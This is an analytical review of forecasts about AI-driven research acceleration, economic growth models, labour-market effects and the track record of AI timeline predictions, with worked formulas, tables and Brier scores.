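- If labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, labour's contribution has to be squared. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
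- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. This brings the uplift to perhaps 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report. It is also four times the 2.5-fold uplift that Greenblatt's formula gives for METR's figures, mainly because that formula converts labour directly into overall progress, skipping her first and third steps. Her first step assumes that algorithms normally supply half to two thirds of progress. Kaplan's account is closer to their supplying nearly all of it. If they do, and AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold, the uplift before the third step is only about 3.

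She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but she assumes that the labour required rises with the square of the pace of algorithmic progress. This makes the present uplift look so large, and it also makes the next acceleration harder. Doubling the pace again would take four times as much labour, plus enough to make up for the ideas already used. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI supplied that much labour.

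In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. He thinks METR's evidence makes the first link much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of progress on the capability index appears to have produced a great deal of extra labour. He has become only slightly more confident about the second link. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps but doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

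The two-input formula supports his distinction. By Cotra's first step, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 means algorithms are improving a little more than twice as fast. That is just above the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.5, but far below the ceiling of 16 for an elasticity of 0.8. Even the comparison with the lower ceiling is shaky, because Anthropic may also have increased its computing power for experiments. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute the gains to spending on computing, which is growing even faster.

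Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). One of his reasons, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), is the number of mathematical results in October, which he thinks surpassed the previous decade's progress. He asks what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but points out that companies are investing far more in automating it.

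The comparison with mathematics is strong evidence about AI's ability to produce ideas but weak evidence about bottlenecks. A proof needs no experiment, so mathematics is close to the single-input model, in which progress depends only on labour. Machine learning would be similar only if better ideas can make up for a limited supply of test runs, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors changed their views the most. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Davidson is less convinced, and thinks it is still uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

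*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion on 27 November in which Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it around 20%. Those odds are closer than their reputations suggest. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasters in a METR pilot study in August 2025 were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029.

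### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam made the most detailed sceptical argument in a September 2026 guest essay for Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion. He estimates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but with diminishing returns continuing after that. He thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

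He also thinks full autonomy is further away than benchmarks imply. OpenAI's agents needed help on, or failed, 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and an automated researcher would have to complete many such tasks in sequence. An Anthropic chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none fully autonomously. Chan and colleagues instead cite an Anthropic figure showing that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The two figures are compatible because work done under light supervision isn't fully autonomous. But the increase over five months matters more to a forecast than the absence of fully autonomous work.

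Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is too weak at present, but by a smaller margin. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

They assume a return to research of 1 and estimate from past models that a unit of software progress (a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over roughly that period. That is about 9% a point, a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

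Slightly different inputs produce Naam's answer. With Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain for researchers, the gain per point drops to about 6%. If labour accounts for half of research effort, the contribution to research halves to about 3%, and the loop would have to be more than five times stronger to reach the threshold. But other published figures put the loop close to the threshold. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year while research input triples, the return to research is 1.6 and the required gain per point falls to about 9%, almost exactly what Anthropic's staff reported. The available data aren't enough to tell whether the loop is well short of the threshold or close to it.

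Another reply, which doesn't depend on these inputs, is that the 9% is an average over a period that began when coding agents hardly helped. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. A weak loop today is poor evidence about what would happen once AI could do the whole job. Naam's argument about that case depends on his other claim, that returns would still diminish fast enough after full automation, which is again a claim about *r*.

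Naam and the economists are closer on what a partial acceleration might look like. Naam already sees narrow superintelligence in formal mathematics and expects more of it wherever machines can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could speed up progress in the skills used to optimise algorithms without doing the same for the abilities the wider economy needs. The acceleration could also run out. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. The temporary growth would look like the start of an explosion on a capability chart until the other process came to use most of the computing power.

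### Measurements that would separate the models

In the most useful test, a laboratory would increase its research labour while holding computing power for experiments fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

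Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to reveal the elasticity, though. With twice the labour on the same chips, the two-input formula gives 1.33 times the research output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2, a difference few managers could detect. Ten times the labour gives 1.8 and 4.3 times the output, which a trial might distinguish. Agents make such a trial affordable for the first time, provided the laboratory doesn't run them on chips taken from the experiments.

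Taste needs a different test because it can make each experiment more valuable without increasing the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. The faster-growing multiplier in *TasteVal* also suggests that models are getting better at picking experiments within a given problem. A taste-only singularity requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and neither result shows whether that is happening.

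A laboratory could use its own records to test whether the best available research projects are yielding less over time, and whether models' improving judgement in choosing projects makes up the difference. It could give successive models everything its researchers knew on a past date, ask them which of the proposed projects to run on a fixed budget of chips, and compare their choices with what later worked. The models' training data would have to end before that date so that they could not already know the results. Repeating the exercise for later dates would show how the yield and the models' judgement had changed.

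## Economic models and economic data

An AI that sped up its own development would not automatically speed up hospitals, building sites or government offices, so people who expect the same AI capabilities can still disagree widely about economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary by Shenk, collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade. The forecasts range from about 0.1% to 30%. The low ones differ mostly because forecasters put different numbers into the same short calculation, while the highest ones require a different kind of model.

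### The calculation behind the lowest forecast

The lowest figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain) rises by:

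TFP gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu took both inputs from earlier studies. One implied that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9% of output. Another, on computer vision, found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of such work, which leaves 4.6% of output. In two experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%:

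4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That gain is spread over a decade, so it amounts to about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person depends far more on context, and it may take years to find out whether the decision was good.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The alternative values here are illustrative:

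| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Calculation | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% × 23% × 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Automation pays in every task AI can help with | 19.9% × 100% × 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28 |
| AI can help with half of output | 50% × 23% × 14.4% | 1.7% | 0.16 |
| AI saves twice as much on each task | 19.9% × 23% × 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| All three | 50% × 100% × 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.4 |

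No single change does much, but together they multiply the gain by more than 20. The result in the last row is close to Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached 0.5 to 1.3 points by varying the adoption rate and the share of tasks worth automating. These economists agree on the method but disagree about how much work AI can do and how soon employers will find it worthwhile to use.

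Shenk's commentary understates the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the highest growth scenario. It compares a gain of 0.71%, from another version of Acemoglu's estimate, with a scenario by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia in which growth is 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71% gain is spread over ten years, so the yearly figures differ by a factor of more than 200.

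No plausible inputs would make Acemoglu's formula produce growth of 30% a year. If AI did half the economy's tasks at no cost, the formula would give a total gain of 50%, or about 4% a year for a decade. Growth of 30% a year would make the economy almost 14 times as large over that decade. Hulten's theorem, which the formula is based on, is also reliable only for small changes.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu excluded AI's most important effects from the outset, above all its effect on research. Making tasks cheaper raises output once, but faster research could raise it a little more every year. For example, productivity growth might double if more scientific fields could make progress with deep learning.

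### Models in which growth explodes

In an ordinary economy, firms can't keep growing just by buying machines, because they run out of people to work with them. The explosive-growth models remove this limit. AI and robots replace people in nearly every task, so each new machine is also a new worker, and output grows in proportion to capital:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

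In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model today's economy as investing 20% of its output, having capital worth two and a half years of output, and losing 5% of that capital to wear each year. With these values, growth is 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year, even if the population stays the same. If machines become twice as productive, the same investment produces 11% growth. If they become four times as productive, growth is 27%, which is near the top of Shenk's range.

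Research can supply those improvements. A larger economy can pay for more of it, and if AI also does the research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. This is the laboratories' feedback loop extended to the whole economy. It has the same weakness, since the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

The economists and forecasters who study these models consider explosive growth uncertain. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, conditional on developers building AI that can broadly replace human labour. Regulation, physical limits or a failure to make AI do what people intend could prevent such growth, so someone can accept the models and still doubt that it will happen.

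### The slowest necessary task

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, also think growth would explode if machines did everything, but they expect that to take a long time. In their model every task is necessary, so the slow ones are weak links that hold back the rest, just as a car factory that has run out of brakes can't finish a car, however fast its robots weld.

If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, total output would be multiplied by:

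(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but between tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to half of all paid labour, which is about a third:

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinite productivity in a third of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
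| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Their preferred value is 0.3, and they give the first figure in the last column as 18%. If we apply the same formula to Acemoglu's 4.6% of output, with an elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in those tasks would add only 4.8% to output, or about half a percentage point a year for a decade. A much larger gain would require AI to do more kinds of work, since getting even better at the same work would add little.

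Automating the last few tasks would add the most to output. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would make output about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%, which might include looking after a confused patient at night or rewiring an old house. If machines took over those tasks too, growth would explode.

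Jones and Tonetti also simulated how quickly this might happen. Since 1950, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If that gap persists, growth would reach only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 would be 13% above its old trend. In the computer industry, the gap has been 9.5 points. If machines everywhere improved at that pace, growth would exceed 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

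In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. The disputed question of whether machines can do those final tasks could therefore decide the long-run outcome without visibly affecting any growth statistics that people now alive are likely to use.

The historical evidence behind the simulations is weaker than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

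Critics mostly question whether the past is a good guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that in the model, one general stock of ideas improves all tasks, whereas companies would work hardest on whatever was holding them back. This is a strong objection, because a bottleneck becomes more profitable to remove as everything around it gets cheaper. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. That change matters less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people in any task they can do at a lower cost. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that today's machines can't.

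In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones's work discussed there. The forecast is higher mainly because it has automation arriving earlier than Jones was willing to imagine. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, a task he expects to remain. AI agents now make some decisions of that kind, such as which experiment to run next. The weak-link argument requires only that some necessary task, not this particular one, stay human for a long time.

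### The assumptions and the camps

Shenk traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions. The first is whether AI's failures at hard, context-dependent work are temporary. Acemoglu treats easy and hard tasks as different in kind, while Korinek sees a continuous scale that AI is moving up. The second is whether institutions will slow adoption. AI can read many medical images better than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulators, insurers and liability for missed tumours. The third is whether AI can automate discovery. In the models, these correspond to the share of tasks AI can do, how soon firms let it do them, and whether the result is a one-time gain or permanently faster growth.

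Each assumption can be checked against data. If Acemoglu is right about hard tasks, copywriters' pay should fall relative to that of nurses and electricians. If institutions aren't much of an obstacle, adoption should speed up in health care as well as in technology and finance. If AI can automate discovery, patents per dollar of research should rise and more drugs should succeed in trials. In May 2026 Shenk judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics on all of these. The autumn's mathematical proofs have since weakened their case in mathematics. But mathematical research needs no laboratory or regulatory approval, and patents and drug trials take years to show a change.

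Forecasts about jobs introduce another disagreement. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the participants into three camps that differ on two questions:

| Camp | Will AI soon be able to do most office work, and spread quickly? | Will new work make up for the jobs lost? |
|---|---|---|
| The alarmed, such as Amodei | Yes, over roughly a decade or less | No, or too slowly |
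| The patient, such as Acemoglu and Narayanan | No, it will take several decades | Workers and firms will have time to adjust |
| The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen | They disagree among themselves | Yes |

Amodei and Andreessen could agree about what every future AI model will be able to do and still disagree about unemployment, because their dispute depends largely on demand for what workers produce. If AI lets one programmer do the work of two, programmers will all keep their jobs only if customers want at least twice as much software. Tawil gives examples of both outcomes. A shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one supervisor sells no more groceries, so it needs fewer people. Finnish manufacturers that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23% because they used the machines to make new products.

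The excited camp also includes the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, who think AI could create more good work than it destroys, but only if companies and governments use it for that purpose. Listing them in a matrix simply as optimists about jobs would misrepresent their policy argument as a forecast.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Researchers who expect slow economic effects have changed their argument as models have improved. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI methods, the products built with them and the adoption of those products each advance at a different speed, and that economic effects would take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think organisations will determine how quickly the economic effects arrive.

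Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials. Even instant discovery would cut the total by only a third, from 12 years to eight. AI could still help in other ways, such as by finding better candidates for trials so that fewer fail.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the eight years as fixed. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently. Their position therefore combines a forecast with a programme of reform. By their own argument, effects would come faster if governments carried out the reforms.

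They also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. That result concerns capability, so better agents could overturn it within a year without affecting the argument about organisations. A better test of that argument would be to find a task that AI has done cheaply and reliably for several years but that most organisations still do the old way.

The most direct reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. Electric motors could not redesign factories to make use of them, but a capable agent could connect itself to a company's old software, write the compliance documents and train the staff. Shenk gives this as a reason adoption might be faster than in the past. The argument is strongest where office work causes the delay. An agent can complete a licence application in minutes,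 but it can't make a cautious regulator approve it.

New companies could also bypass old ones. A bank might need ten years to reorganise around AI, while a start-up can start out that way and take the bank's customers. In a trial that Tawil cites, early-stage start-ups randomly chosen for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This is good evidence that organisation affects how much a firm gains from AI, since the others could buy AI too. It is much weaker evidence that start-ups will displace incumbents, because doubling the revenue of a very small company takes little business from a large one.

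These replies are strongest if AI becomes able to run a whole business. Kapoor and Narayanan partly conceded this in their 2025 statement with the *AI 2027* side, when they agreed that strong AGI would not behave like a normal technology. With less capable AI, both sides can expect new firms in software and professional services to adopt it first, and hospitals and government to adopt it last. They disagree about how long hospitals and government can slow the rest of the economy.

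### Separating capability from its effects

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors (Karger et al.) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the probability of each of three levels of AI capability in 2030, and forecast the economy both overall and at each level. The survey took them about eight hours on average.

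In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. These are the median forecasts for annual growth in American GDP:

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
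| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts expect growth 20 years after the arrival of such machines to be far below that in the explosive models. Economists explained their forecasts by comparing AI with electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

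Karger and colleagues then divided the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how capable AI would be accounted for only 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about the AI.

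Despite the 0.3% figure, the economists did disagree about capabilities. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But most expected rapid progress to add only about one point to growth, so raising its chance from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. For someone who expects 30% growth in that scenario, the same change would move the forecast by nearly four points. Disagreement about capabilities therefore matters little among people who think capabilities have little effect on growth, but it could matter a great deal between them and Bayesian Investor.

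The design may also hide some disagreement about AI. If one person imagines a system that only just meets the rapid standard and another imagines one far beyond it, the calculation would count their different growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. Still, an economist who expects 3.5% growth from machines that outperform people at most work clearly disagrees with the explosive-growth camp about more than when those machines will arrive.

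### Young workers

The most disputed labour-market evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in 2025 that, after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others. Tawil reports that a November version of the study puts the decline at 16%. Because the decline is relative, 16% could mean that employment fell by 8% in exposed jobs while rising by 10% elsewhere. Older workers and less exposed occupations saw little effect.

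This fits the alarmed view, especially Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs. Because pay in the exposed jobs rose, it also fits a milder account in which employers hire fewer junior staff while experienced staff become more valuable.

Several economists have questioned whether AI caused the decline, and Karger and colleagues summarise their work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were directly replacing young workers, the decline should have been larger at those firms. J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

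The Danish result is the strongest of these replies, but it doesn't rule out an effect in the United States. Danish firms may have used AI differently, and an employer might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them later. The timing is also weak evidence about the cause, because interest rates rose sharply in the year ChatGPT appeared and technology companies cut hiring. All these studies mostly predate the agents that could take over whole programming projects.

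### Adoption and revenue

Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ more than fivefold. The US Census Bureau's figures put adoption below 10% in most sectors, according to Shenk, while an index from the payments company Ramp passed 50% in mid-2026, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*. Ramp tracks spending by its own customers, who are probably quicker than most to buy new software, while the Census Bureau surveys a much broader set of firms. This difference complicates using the lower figure to support the patient camp or the higher one to support the alarmed camp.

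Neither figure measures how much work AI does. Firms answer the Census survey with a yes or no, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around agents. The share of working hours assisted by AI would be more informative. Karger and colleagues give an estimate of 3.35% for 2024, and the median economist in their study expected 10.1% in 2030, or 24.2% if AI progressed rapidly.

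Revenue at least shows what customers will pay. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November but had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is under 0.2% of American GDP, but it would pass 4% of today's GDP by late 2029 if it tripled every year instead of staying flat.

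The pause is consistent with the view that businesses can't absorb AI quickly, but customers may have moved to a rival, and prices for a given level of ability keep falling. Revenue is also a poor measure of benefit, because a firm that saves $1,000 by using $10 worth of AI adds only $10 to a laboratory's sales.

### Growth, productivity and the labour share

On 25 November 2026 the US government raised its estimate of economic growth in the third quarter of 2026 to an annual rate of 4.3%, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is above the median economist's growth forecast for a scenario of rapid AI progress, but the forecast is for a five-year average, and growth in a single quarter is often that high. Much of the growth came from investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the models it runs ever make anyone more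 productive, so the figure is equally consistent with an approaching take-off and an investment bubble.

Productivity data are more relevant. The increase in output per hour over the year to the third quarter, given in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), was at the low end of its range for the past two years. This is some evidence against the view that AI would have transformed the economy by now. It can't confirm Acemoglu's estimate, because an extra 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. An extra 1.5 points should eventually be visible, but most forecasts of that size are based on adoption building up over a decade. Firms that are still reorganising may also pay for AI well before they get much from it, as happened with computers.

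The labour share has moved more clearly. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The economists in Karger's survey expected the labour share to fall, but the survey used a measure that isn't comparable with this one and stood at 55.5% in 2025.

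The alarmed would expect a falling labour share if software were replacing employees. But the share was already declining before language models existed, and it also falls when profits rise faster than pay, as they can during an investment boom. In Jones and Tonetti's central case, the split between capital and labour stays roughly constant while growth accelerates, so a steady labour share would not have reassured anyone who accepts their model. Company accounts could help distinguish between these explanations. If AI is replacing labour, the share should fall most at firms that use agents heavily, even when the sample excludes firms that sell chips and computing power.

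## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Many people in this dispute have been forecasting AI for years, but few of their forecasts can be scored to help judge whom to believe. Some have no deadline or no clear test, and others fall due years from now. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether the events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

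When a forecast has a probability and a clear outcome, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores:

- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

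Most published forecasts don't include a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Few forecasters are this open about their misses, but the 48% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely the events seemed beforehand, because the same rate would be remarkable for unlikely events and poor for nearly certain ones.

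### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has explained the changes to its forecasts in unusual detail. Its headline dates, which seem to go from 2027 to 2034 and back to 2027, don't all describe the same thing.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median, the date with even odds of the event coming before or after it, was already 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that other members of the team had later medians, and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less considers 2027 the most likely year, but still thinks there is an 80% chance that the explosion won't happen then.

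The 2034 date came from the model the project released that December. 一色 (2026), writing for a Japanese technology site, reported the model's dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The model's website produced those dates from Eli Lifland's parameter values, but HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, presented them as a change of mind by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that journalists had compared an old estimate of the most likely year with the output of a new model that used another person's parameter values.

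Comparing each person's forecasts for a single milestone is more informative. These are for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model, and slower progress than in the scenario |
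| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole team) | Same range | METR's report on Anthropic |

Forecasters moved their dates later more because they corrected their earlier work than because of news about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) breaks down a five-year delay in one coding milestone. About two years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before it fully automates coding, partly because the old model wrongly ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computation that experiments need added about another, and updated parameter values added the rest. Shortages of electricity, data centres and chips could explain only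 a small part of the delay, although 一色 attributed it to them.

The moves to earlier dates had more to do with events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on coding speed-ups and revenue, because nobody knew what time horizon full automation of coding would require. The forecast dates moved only slightly.

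METR's estimate then implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the model's probability of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate of the smaller speed-up in May made the date later, and most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They now think this milestone is more likely than not in 2027, which is a stronger forecast than the one in April 2025.

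This record contains evidence of both responsiveness and instability. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said that a slowdown in benchmark trends was more likely than not within a year or two, and that he would move his dates earlier if growth continued at the same pace. The trends sped up, and he moved his dates earlier. But he also wrote that he had private information and expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates. Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't revise right away, and the same question applies to Kokotajlo.

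The larger concern is that modelling choices alone can move the dates by years. Lifland's median moved four years later in nine months, and in November the team could not say with confidence why its model had failed. One forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April update placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his own numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the November revisions on other grounds, saying that people were correcting their failure to update months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

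The November forecast will be unusually easy to check because 2027 ends in 13 months. It assumes that developers don't deliberately slow down, so if they do, a missed date wouldn't necessarily prove the forecast wrong.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the two groups equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score that AI later reached on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and experts had given it 21.4%.

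Despite their good record on politics and economics, the superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the two forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

In 2025, the LEAP panel considered a harder mathematical question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. The median forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. The upper-quartile forecast of 81% scores 0.04, and the lower-quartile forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

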